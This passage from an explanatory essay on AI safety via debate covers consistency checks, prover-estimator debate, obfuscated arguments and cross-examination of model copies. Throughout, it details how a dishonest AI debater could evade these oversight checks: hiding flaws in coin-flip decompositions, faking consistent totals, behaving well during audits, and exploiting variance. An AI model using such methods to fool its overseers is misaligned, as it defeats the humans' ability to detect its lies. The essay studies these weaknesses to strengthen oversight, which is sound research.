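Different models could also write the legs, though measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest the gain would be modest. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong, and sharing an underlying architecture added about eight. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, more than three times the rate expected by chance. By that measure, choosing unrelated models removes roughly a third of the excess agreement. Choosing the strongest models available restores some of that agreement, because accurate models resemble each other more.

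Using different models also conflicts with an assumption of the theory. In the comments on the post, Irving wrote that the protocol assumes Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would, so that Alice cannot hide things from Bob. If Alice is a very different or stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. A third model could write a leg without replacing either debater, but Bob would face an argument built from knowledge he may not have.

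A less demanding rule would require Alice to declare the premises her legs share. If the meta-analysis and the large trial both assume that exam marks measure learning, she would list that assumption as a separate subclaim that must hold, with the two studies as alternatives below it. The judge would then know that the second study cannot protect against a mistake about exam marks, and where extra checking would be most useful. Bob could enforce the rule by quoting two subclaims from different legs that depend on the same undeclared premise. The judge would only have to confirm that both depend on it, and could then count the legs as one.

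The rule depends on someone noticing the shared premise. Knight and Leveson's students found the same parts of the problem hard, but they had no shared premise to declare. A lying Alice's obfuscated legs need not share a premise either.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* suggests that a judge who cannot list the common causes of error might still estimate their total effect from past debates. An auditor would take steps that Alice had checked twice, establish the right answers, and count how often both checks were wrong. In the ten-step example, if a tenth of the errors were shared, 1,000 audited steps would contain about 2.3 double errors on average, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. Those counts are too small to tell the two cases apart with confidence, but with 10,000 steps the expected counts would be about 23 and 4, which is a clear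 difference.

Few real questions have 10,000 steps whose answers someone can establish, and the result would apply only to similar steps. The post also concedes that a patient adversary could behave well during the audit and introduce a shared flaw afterwards.

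## Checking sibling subclaims against each other

An auditor can compare Alice's statements with each other, as with the two enrolment figures for study 12, without any questions whose answers are already known, but needs thousands of such questions to measure how often her errors coincide.

A consistency check between siblings tests whether subclaims under the same parent can all be true together. Checking them only in pairs can miss a contradiction. For example, any two of the claims "Every student who took caffeine passed", "Maria took caffeine" and "Maria failed" can be true together, but all three cannot.

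A contradiction between subclaims does not show which of them is false, and whether that matters depends on the combining rule. If the parent needs all its subclaims to be true, any contradiction defeats it. If it needs only one, it can still hold. If it needs a majority, each contradiction removes at least one subclaim from the count, as long as no subclaim appears in two contradictions. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are sound and support her claim, and Bob finds 17 pairs among the 66 that cannot both be sound, with no paper in two pairs. At least 17 of her answers are then wrong, which leaves at most 49 of the 66, short of the 50 she needs for a majority. Bob can show this without anyone checking the papers individually.

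Agreement between subclaims does not by itself prove them true, since a careful liar's statements agree too. For this reason, a commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post doubted that comparing arguments would settle the disputes people care about most. The commenter argued that false beliefs come in sets, and that people use the other beliefs in a set to explain away any contradiction that one of them causes.

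Siblings can also be true, agree with each other, and still fail to support the parent. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters made arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall impression was misleading, so Bob could not attack any single claim. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which side's answer looks better given everything both have said in that round, so that Bob could make the misleading impression the subject of the next round.

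### A table added up two ways

Suppose Alice claims that 60 students dropped out of the large trial. She can support the total with three subclaims about years of study or three about doses:

| | No caffeine | Low dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Second year | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Third year | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 |

She copies the nine counts from the trial's records and takes the totals from its published report. While copying, she writes 21 instead of 12 in the third-year row. That row now adds up to 39 instead of 30, and the low-dose column to 34 instead of 25. Every other row and column matches its published total. The only count in both the faulty row and the faulty column is the 21, and both sums are too high by 9, so the count should be 12. If she had broken the total down only by year, she would know that the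 third-year row had an error, but not which of its three counts was wrong.

A mistake in a total makes different checks fail. If she miscopies the third-year total as 13, that row fails and the three row totals no longer add up to 60, but every column passes.

The table has 16 numbers and eight checks: three rows, three columns, and the two sets of totals against the 60. If one, two or three numbers are wrong, at least one check will fail. If Alice gets each number wrong 1% of the time, independently, 85% of her tables will have no errors and 14% will have exactly one, which she can find and correct from the table alone. The other 1.1% will have two or more errors, and at least one check will almost always fail. If she copied only the nine counts and added them up, 8.6% of her tables would contain an error that nothing in the table revealed.

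These figures assume that the totals come from a source other than her own counts. If she writes 21 instead of 12 and then calculates the totals from her counts, she gets 39 for the row, 34 for the column and 69 overall, and all eight checks pass.

A liar can do the same on purpose. To make the trial look better, Alice changes the 12 to 2, the third-year total to 20, the low-dose total to 15 and the overall total to 50. Every check passes. She needs at least four changes to do this, but they take only a little arithmetic. A further breakdown, by the subject each student was taking, would force her to change at least one more total. This would not help Bob much if he has to look up counts at random, because all the false totals come from one false count, and his chance of picking it is still 1 in 9.

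Bob does better if he can check a total against a source that Alice did not write. Three of the 15 numbers below the overall total are now false, so if he could look up one of them at random, he would expose her 1 time in 5.

All of this assumes that the judge can see the whole table. Another commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote contradictory or unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debates in practice and agreed that it would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

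### A false argument whose steps agree

Alice knew which number in the table was false, but Barnes and Christiano's example in formal logic shows that a debater can argue for a false claim without contradiction and without knowing which step is false.

Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell, such as that some extremely distant digit of pi is even. She then offers two subclaims:

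- (1) A
- (2) If A, then F

In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Because F is false, exactly one of her subclaims is false. It is subclaim (1) if the digit is odd and subclaim (2) if the digit is even.

If Bob attacks (1), Alice picks another coin-flip statement, B, and supports (1) with two more subclaims. If he attacks (2), she does the same with a statement C:

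- (1.1) If B, then A
- (1.2) If (1.1), then A
- (2.1) If C, then (2)
- (2.2) If (1.1) were replaced by (2.1) and A by (2), the same step as (1.2): if (2.1), then (2)

Subclaims (1.1) and (1.2) are easier to read in another form. The first is equivalent to "A or not B" and the second to "A or B". Between them they establish A whether or not B is true. In the same way, (2.1) amounts to "(2) or not C" and (2.2) to "(2) or C". Going through the cases shows which leaf is false:

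| A | The other unknown | The false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) | 25% |
| False | B is false | (1.2) | 25% |
| True | C is true | (2.1) | 25% |
| True | C is false | (2.2) | 25% |

If A and F were both true, all four leaves would be true, whether or not B and C were. The leaves therefore do not contradict each other, and a judge who compares the siblings without already knowing that F is false will find no inconsistency.

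Bob knows that F is false, but this helps him very little. Subclaims (1.1) and (1.2) can both be true if A is true, and (2.1) and (2.2) can both be true if A is false. Any three of the four leaves can be true together, but not all four. If Alice continues for seven rounds, any 127 of the 128 leaves can be true together, so a check would have to cover every leaf to expose the error. At the top of the tree, A and "if A, then F" cannot both be true when F is false. But the judge would have to accept that F is false to see the contradiction, and whether F is false is the question under debate.

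### Answers that depend on each other

In this example, Bob knows something about the siblings together but not about either one alone. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty when they let debaters answer with probabilities, and called it the problem of dependent answers. In their example, the dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is confident of the answer for other reasons, so he knows A and B cannot both be true, but he doesn't know which is false.

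If the rules require Bob to give separate probabilities for A and B, he can only say 50% for each. Bob is sure that A and B are not both true, but these answers leave that out. Anyone who treats A and B as independent will then conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true and Alice is right.

The solution was for both debaters to answer each question in Alice's series assuming that her earlier answers are correct. Bob then says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. Multiplying these gives a 0% probability that both are true, which is what he believes.

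The method works for longer lists. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and Bob knows that exactly one is false, but not which one. He gives the first a 90% chance of being true. If the first is true, the false one is among the other nine, so he gives the second 89%. Continuing this way, assuming each earlier subclaim is true, he gives the ninth 50% and the tenth 0%, so the probability that all ten are true is zero.

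Probabilities also need a suitable scoring rule. In another example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest probability of a statement is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply picks whichever answer turned out closer, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. They instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability each gave to the outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the exaggerator then gains about 0.03 bits when the statement is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, for an average loss of 0.12 bits.

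Conditioning lets Bob express what he knows, but it does not prove him right. In the factoring example, he can say that there is a 50% chance of no factor below X, and that if there is none below X, there is certainly one above it. Alice disputes the second claim, so the debate moves to the range above X, under the assumption that no factor lies below. If the factors are below X, the judge will search above it, find nothing, and side with Alice. Barnes and Christiano wrote that their final rules, which included conditioning, did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

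### Checking each level against the one above

Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes a statement of uncertainty the whole of Bob's job. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. He never attacks a subclaim or chooses where the debate goes. In the corrected version of the protocol, a debate over a tree with d levels runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is. The protocol draws "true" at random with probability p and "false" otherwise, and pays Alice 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer. Here ρ is the stability bound that the rules assume.
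2. Alice bets that p is too low, too high or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the 2^q possible sets of answers to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one set of answers from that distribution and applies the combining rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice bet "too low", she receives (result − p)/ρ^d. If she bet "too high", she receives (p − result)/ρ^d. Otherwise she receives nothing.
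6. Alice picks a subclaim. The probability that Bob's distribution implies for it becomes the new p, and the players return to step 2. Each round's payments are ρ times larger than the last.
7. At a leaf, Alice bets once more, and the judge decides whether the leaf is true, relying on a fresh copy of Alice for any supporting material. She receives the difference between the verdict and p, with the sign of her bet, and no scaling.

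Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Step 5 is the consistency check. The average result over the random draw equals the probability that Bob's distribution gives to the parent. If he gave the parent 10% but his distribution implies 40%, Alice earns 0.3/ρ^d on average by betting "too low". The protocol does not check whether either figure is correct, and the judge plays no part until the debate reaches a leaf.

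Bob can easily express a contradiction between siblings in this format. If Alice offers two subclaims that cannot both be true, he assigns zero probability to every set of answers in which both are true. If the subclaims are combined with "all", his distribution then gives the parent zero probability, whichever of the two is false.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the large trial found an effect, and supports it with three subclaims that must all hold: the trial assigned students at random, few dropped out, and the caffeine group got better marks. The tree has one level and ρ is 3. An honest Bob gives every claim a probability of 100%, and Alice earns 1/9, or about 0.11.

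If Bob lies and says that the claim is only 10% likely, Alice's opening payment falls to 0.01 on average, and she bets that his probability is too low. To stay consistent, he must also doubt the subclaims, and his best option is to spread that doubt across all three. He gives 10% to the case where all three hold and 30% to each case where exactly one fails. His probabilities for the claim and the subclaims now agree, so the consistency check earns Alice nothing. But he has put each subclaim at only 70%. Alice picks any of them and bets "too low", the judge confirms that it is true, and she earns 0.30, for a total of 0.31.

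He could instead have returned to the truth one step earlier by giving all three subclaims 100%. The penalty is the same at whichever step he stops lying, and for the jump from 10% to 100% it would also have been 0.9/3 = 0.30.

The example also shows why the payments must grow. Bob turned an error of 90 percentage points about the parent into an error of 30 points about each subclaim. If every payment had the same weight, he would save 0.9 at the start and lose 0.3 at the end. Stability limits how much he can shrink an error by spreading it over the level below, so payments that grow by a factor of ρ are always enough to offset this reduction.

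### One hidden flaw

Bob's honest response to an obfuscated argument is also to spread his doubt across the subclaims. Suppose Alice's false claim depends on ten subclaims all being true. One is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which.

Bob gives the parent claim a probability of 0 and gives 10% to each of the ten cases in which exactly one subclaim is false. Those cases also imply that the parent has no chance of being true, so his estimates for the parent and the subclaims are consistent. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90%. Alice will probably pick a true one, and then Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q, or 0.1. If she bets "too low", she gains 0.1 units nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, before scaling, so her expected gain is zero.

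Alice can obfuscate again by breaking the chosen subclaim into ten more. Bob now gives 90% to the case where all ten hold and 1% to each case where exactly one is false, which puts each subclaim at 99%. When Alice picks a true one, he is off by 1/q², or 0.01. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is again zero, and Bob never had to find the flaw.

Something similar had happened earlier in the physics debates. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post pointed out that in the tree about a ball on a string, the honest debater doubted every component equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to show that the doubt is misplaced in a particular direction, and she doesn't know enough to do that.

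The protection works only on average. With two levels of ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and ρ set to 10 so that the rules allow such arguments, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns 1/10³, or 0.001, in every debate. An obfuscating Alice who bets only at the leaf earns 0.01 in 99% of debates and loses 0.99 in the rest. A comparison based on a single debate would nearly always favor the liar, just as the 99.99% answer nearly always beat the honest 98% answer. The liar's average is lower by only 0.001, while her scores vary by about 0.1, so it would take something like 10,000 debates to detect the difference. More stable arguments make this much easier, since an honest Alice earns 0.125 per debate with two levels and a ρ of 2.

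### The theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her decomposition, and that on all but a fraction γ the decomposition is ρ-stable. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
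- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses and any margin η above zero, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings below (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs a circuit of size proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits, and he may consult Alice's strategy at every step.

If Alice answers every question honestly, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers a fifth of them wrongly, Bob can limit her to 80% of that plus the margin η. Lying therefore earns her less than honesty as long as η is smaller than the missing 20%. With a ρ of 4 and two levels, honesty earns 1/64, or about 0.016, so η has to be below 0.003. The 1/η² in Bob's complexity is then more than 100,000.

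Bob's strategy in the soundness half depends on Alice's, so the result applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if all but a fraction ε of questions meet the conditions and the margins are suitably small, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly in any such equilibrium. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

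The protocol requires stability only for completeness, and Barnes's main reservation is about cases where an honest Alice cannot provide it. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. She had posed the problem there as distinguishing some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

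For example, suppose the rules set ρ at 4, but Alice's true claim rests on four levels of ten subclaims that must all hold. A stable argument of that depth would earn her 1/4⁵, or about 0.001. A dishonest Bob can say that one hidden flaw makes the claim false, and spread his doubt as before. By the time they reach a leaf, he is off by only 0.0001, so Alice earns only that much. This is a tenth of what she should earn, and the difference between it and the zero that an obfuscating liar averages is almost too small to detect.

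Barnes also objected that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, because it required a parent claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected version allows such arguments if ρ is set high enough, but Alice's reward for honesty then shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level.

### Why width is expensive

Bob cannot work out which subclaims are true, so he aims for probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. A test here is a small program that can use Alice's help. It takes the question, a set of answers to the subclaims, and Bob's distribution over such answers, and returns a score. Bob's distribution is *indistinguishable* from the truth if no test gives noticeably different average scores to the true answers and to answers drawn from the distribution. Alice's bets are tests of this kind,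 so she could reliably profit from them only if she could tell the two apart.

The proof constructs such a distribution by repeated correction. Bob starts by giving every set of answers the same probability. If some test can distinguish his distribution from the truth by more than δ, he uses that test to adjust the probabilities and tries again. A standard result about this kind of learning limits the number of corrections to roughly 2^q/δ².

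The factor 2^(3q) is the product of three factors of 2^q. The first is the number of corrections. The second arises because each correction has to run the test on all 2^q sets of answers. The third is the work Brown-Cohen and colleagues count for writing out the whole distribution rather than a single probability. The combined factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 papers on caffeine.

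These figures are upper bounds, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob could be. They mention an earlier algorithm whose complexity grows only linearly with the number of sets of answers, but also grows with the size of the debaters' neural networks. Nobody could run their own construction, because each correction uses the true answers. It proves that a Bob of a certain size exists, but training would have to find him.

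When every subclaim must hold, Alice can avoid a large factor by making the tree narrower. Sixteen steps under a single parent give a factor of 2^48, or almost 300 trillion. Splitting them into pairs over four levels reduces it to 64. The narrower tree is no less stable overall, and Alice earns 1/32 instead of 1/256 for being honest.

Splitting a majority claim in the same way makes the argument unstable. Alice could split the claim about 99 papers in two by saying that at least 25 papers in each half support it. Repeating this down to single papers takes seven levels. Both halves have to hold at every split, so ρ is 2 at each level and 2⁷ = 128 overall, compared with 3.9 for a single majority with 66 papers in favour. Her 16 spare papers no longer protect the conclusion. The redundancy that makes an argument stable requires many siblings under one parent, but having many siblings also makes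 their joint distribution hard to handle.

Li and colleagues' sampling protocol avoids the joint distribution, because Bob only needs a weight for each subclaim. They also expect it to train better, because its best strategies do not depend on the opponent, and they argue that training finds such strategies much more reliably than it finds Stackelberg equilibria. Their proof does not cover how well the protocol trains.

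### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first full attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The root claim was that a particular option was correct. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, played prover and estimator. Larger commercial models stood in for the judge and checked each leaf several times, with the majority vote deciding the result.

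They trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 rounds. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the squared error of its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

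A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put each of them near 50%, even though it had access to the passage. Checking consistency between levels reveals little when the levels are about different things.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, and not merely to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, since they list small models, shallow trees and limited computing power among its likely weaknesses and did not test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator as a forecaster, directly on the judge's labels, instead of rewarding it for agreement between its estimates at one level and the next. The part of the protocol that makes it a consistency check therefore remains largely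 untested.

They propose fixing each component separately before trying again. They would use leaf claims that a program can verify, a filtered set of coherent decompositions, and an estimator that has learned to give accurate probabilities before they add an opponent. They would test deep trees with hidden flaws only after that.

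## Questioning separate copies of the same debater

Sibling checks compare statements Alice has already made. They don't help when a statement is vague, because she can decide what it means after she sees which subclaim Bob attacks. Cross-examination lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice that has not seen his choice.

### A word with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, and their prime-counting debate contains a small case of it. Alice is defending the false claim that there are five primes up to 10. She correctly counts three up to 5 and then offers two subclaims:

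- (1) There are two primes between 5 and 10.
- (2) Three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10 make five primes up to 10.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Subclaim (1) | Subclaim (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | True: 5 and 7 | False: Alice has counted 5 twice |
| No | False: only 7 | True |

If Bob attacks (1), Alice says she was including 5, and the judge finds two primes. If he attacks (2), she says she was leaving 5 out, and the sum is right. The debate follows only one branch, so the judge never sees her rely on both meanings.

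Bob could ask what "between" means before choosing a subclaim, but this stops working when a claim has more possible meanings than the debaters have room to sort out. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include or exclude the air bubble inside the ice. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the ice's weight pushes aside. "Weight" also had two meanings, and the displacement might or might not include the air that the iceberg displaces. These four ambiguities allow up to 16 readings, and each debater had only 250 characters per argument.

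In one of these debates, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water spills only if the ice and air together displace more, and they do not. Barnes and colleagues found that an honest debater's explanation of this switch to the judge did not work reliably.

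### Saving a copy

Their rules let Bob question a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing a claim, an objection or an earlier answer. The copy knows nothing of what has happened since. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters, and Bob may quote the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. This is easy to do with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests querying the same model after deleting earlier messages of the debate from its context.

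In the prime-counting debate, Bob asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy says no, so he attacks (1), and the judge finds only one prime, 7. If the copy had said yes, he would have attacked (2). In the iceberg debate, he asks whether the displacement is for the ice alone or for the ice and the air. If it is for the ice alone, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes.

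Alice therefore has to either fix the meaning of every term in advance or risk a contradiction. If she fixes them, at least one of her subclaims is definitely false, and Bob can attack it. If she leaves terms open, each copy has to settle them without knowing what the others have said. If her argument leaves 20 two-way choices open, two copies that settle each one at random will agree on all 20 only about once in a million times.

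Bob may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies are evenly split between two answers, ten responses will include both 99.8% of the time. If nine in ten copies give the same answer, ten responses will include both 65% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, and to rule against anyone caught doing so. Under this rule, an honest Alice can lose because of a slip. If her copies misstate an answer 1% of the time, a dishonest Bob who asks 30 questions ten times each has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote.

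It would be safer for the judge to treat the answer that most copies give as Alice's position. If 11 copies make mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one in a billion questions. A liar would still have to stand by the majority's answer, and Barnes and colleagues' formal argument requires little more than this.

A copy can also evade a question, for example by replying that Bob has framed it wrongly. Barnes and colleagues expected this to hurt Alice later, because Bob could quote her refusal if she relied on a claim she had declined to call true or false. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might beat their rules.

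### Commitments in the open debate

Alice's ordinary statements also commit her. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argue that high-level claims matter most as commitments, because later claims can contradict them. In their example, two debaters dispute whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says it is the collar of an otherwise white cat. Each claim limits what the debater can say next, until one debater contradicts their answer or an earlier claim, or says something specific enough for the judge to check against a pixel.

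Kovařík and Carey expect this to favour the debater who describes the real picture. That debater can get the next answer from the picture, while a liar has to invent one that fits everything said so far. They argue for this but do not prove it. A liar with a good story may go uncaught until the last pixel, the only one the judge checks.

The model they do analyse has no high-level claims; each argument reveals one feature of the world, such as a pixel. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, optimal debaters reach the right answer. With one more feature, the answer can be completely wrong. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 features all hold, and each side has 19 turns. The honest debater cannot show all 20, and the other side only has to avoid revealing the last one. A claim about a dog's ear covers many pixels at once, so commitments to such claims could make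 much shorter debates work.

Commitments cover only what Alice has said. Cross-examination also covers what she would have said if Bob had asked earlier.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

Complexity theory has a close parallel in interactive proofs, where a checker questions a powerful prover that may be lying. A single prover can convince the checker of any true claim in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two provers that cannot communicate with each other can do the same for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. These proofs may be exponentially long.

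Suppose Alice claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The map has a billion regions, and the judge can ask about only two. If the judge asks Alice about two neighbours, she can say "red" and then "blue" whether or not a valid colouring exists. If the judge instead asks two separate copies of her about one region each, neither copy knows the other's question. Each answer can then depend only on the region in that question, so the copies' answers amount to one fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour.

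In a debate, Bob finds that border and tells the judge where to look. The checker in a two-prover proof has no one to do this and must rely on random questions, so the provers must encode the proof in a form that spreads any error widely.

Copies of an honest Alice will also contradict each other if they choose different valid colourings. There are at least six, because swapping any two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one. The copies need a shared convention, such as always choosing the alphabetically first valid colouring.

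This need to coordinate may make training unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they play the same move. Any habit that lets teammates match also lets their opponents predict the move. Barnes and colleagues thought that the game-theoretic version of cross-examination has no equilibrium.

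### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, as a second prover does for interactive proofs. Their sketch starts with a computation that is too long to follow and uses too much memory to write out in the debate. Suppose the computation takes a trillion steps and Alice gives a false final state. She describes the state halfway through, Bob picks the half that contains the error, and about 40 halvings should lead to a single wrong step.

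But Alice's descriptions are too short to specify a state exactly. At the first split, Bob can still find the wrong half. He works out which middle state would make the first half right and which would make the second half right, finds a bit where the two differ, and asks Alice for that bit. After another split, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may be only vaguely described too, and then he can't tell which half is wrong with any manageable number of questions.

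With cross-examination, Bob can question copies of Alice from the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every bit of memory at every step, these copies give one value more than half the time. Bob knows these values, so he can find a step where they don't follow from the step before and steer the debate to it. A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice keeps to her copies' values, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks the early copies for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

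The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. UK AISI states the same condition for the NEXP result in its safety case sketch, and says it is unclear whether debate will work without unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a checker can verify using random choices.

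Cross-examination can still reduce the judge's work when the debaters are limited. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines it as letting the debaters and the judge question "independent, non-communicating copies" of both debaters, and also lets the judge read only part of the transcript. Without cross-examination, the judge's time grows with the memory the computation uses. With it, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step, so the judge's time grows mainly with the length of a single question to a human. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for this procedure of writing everything out and pointing to one error, which needs no saved copies.

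The 2023 protocol also uses copies to make fair random choices. Suppose 75% of human raters would say that a study has a serious flaw, and Alice has to draw a verdict at random with those odds. If she drew it alone, she could pick the verdict that suits her. So each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as one number is truly random and the copy that chose the other could not see it.

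### Where copies don't help

A copy has the same weights as Alice, so it shares her false beliefs. If the model has learnt the wrong rule for pooling studies, every copy will state that rule, and Bob will find no contradiction.

Copies of Alice will also give consistent answers if she has worked out a lie in full. In the table of dropouts, she changed one count from 12 to 2 and adjusted three totals to match. Copies working from the altered table will all report 2. Cross-examination still prevents her from changing the number later, and Bob can attack it if he knows the true count is 12.

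Alice can make an obfuscated argument without planning it. In the factoring example, she claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, so her copies can answer "no" whenever Bob asks whether a range contains one. The answers never conflict, and Bob can't tell which of them is false. Barnes and Christiano had already included cross-examination among the rules that they said did not solve the problem.

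Bob's questions can also reveal which branch the debate has followed. If he asks how long study 12 ran, the copy can guess that the debate has reached that study. He could disguise his interest by asking about other branches too.

To steer the debate, Bob also has to predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because the two debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows. Chen and colleagues object that debate in general assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. A weaker Bob could still ask his questions before choosing a branch, but he would have to guess which ones to ask.

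### Substitutes for people

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for questioning a copy. In *backtracking*, Bob may object when Alice's answer to a question differs from what he expected. The debate then returns to the round the question was about, Alice confirms her answer, and they replay from there, where Bob may choose a different branch. Once they reach the end without backtracking again, the result is the same as if both had fixed their answers in advance. But a debater who is about to lose could keep backtracking, so the method depends on good faith.

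The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob each have a partner, who leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed an answer to suit the current branch, he can challenge it. Her partner then reads the debate up to the original statement, with any notes she has left, and answers the same question. Bob's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from Alice's partner. Bob's team wins if the guess is right.

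Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it. A reader pointed out that a dishonest team would want to use this version as soon as its chance of winning fell below 50%, because a blind guess is right half the time. Even an honest Alice and her honest partner may answer an obscure question differently. In the version that Barnes and Christiano described later in 2020, the teammate answers Bob's questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

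*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing cross-examination from American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities. After each opening speech, the other team questions the speaker for three minutes. The speaker has heard the whole debate and remembers every earlier answer, so this doesn't test one copy against another. The post doesn't propose saved copies or checks between sibling subclaims. Its author added an update the next day after finding Barnes's 2020 posts.

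Commenters who had debated competitively doubted that such formats would transfer. One, who works on AI debate, noted that human debaters present their whole case at the start, while the theory of AI debate deals with arguments too large to write out.

### Tests on language models

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses questioning to detect false statements by language models. An examiner model receives another model's claim, questions that model for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In the paper's opening example, a model has said that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but the same model answers Hymenaeus when the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is.

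Across several models and sets of questions, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. In one test, ChatGPT played both roles and about 19% of its original claims were wrong. One version of the method caught 76% of the false claims, and 87% of its rejections were correct. At these rates, out of 1,000 claims, it would catch about 145 of the 191 false ones and wrongly reject about 22 true ones.

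These results suggest that questioning can expose slips and guesses. They are much weaker evidence that it can expose lies, because the model under examination had no incentive to defend its claim. It could also see its earlier answers, so it could keep later ones consistent with them. Since the same model could play both roles, the examiner may sometimes have rejected a claim because it could produce the right answer itself, without finding a contradiction.

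Meyerson and colleagues were not studying debate, but they came closer to testing separate copies when they ran the same Towers of Hanoi steps twice. No step was wrong in both runs, so comparing them would have exposed every error. A comparison would miss more errors on knowledge questions, where Kim and colleagues found that even different models often choose the same wrong answer.

Testing whether cross-examination exposes lies would require rewarding a model for getting a false claim accepted, then questioning copies of it that cannot see each other's answers.

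## Redundancy against the judge's own errors

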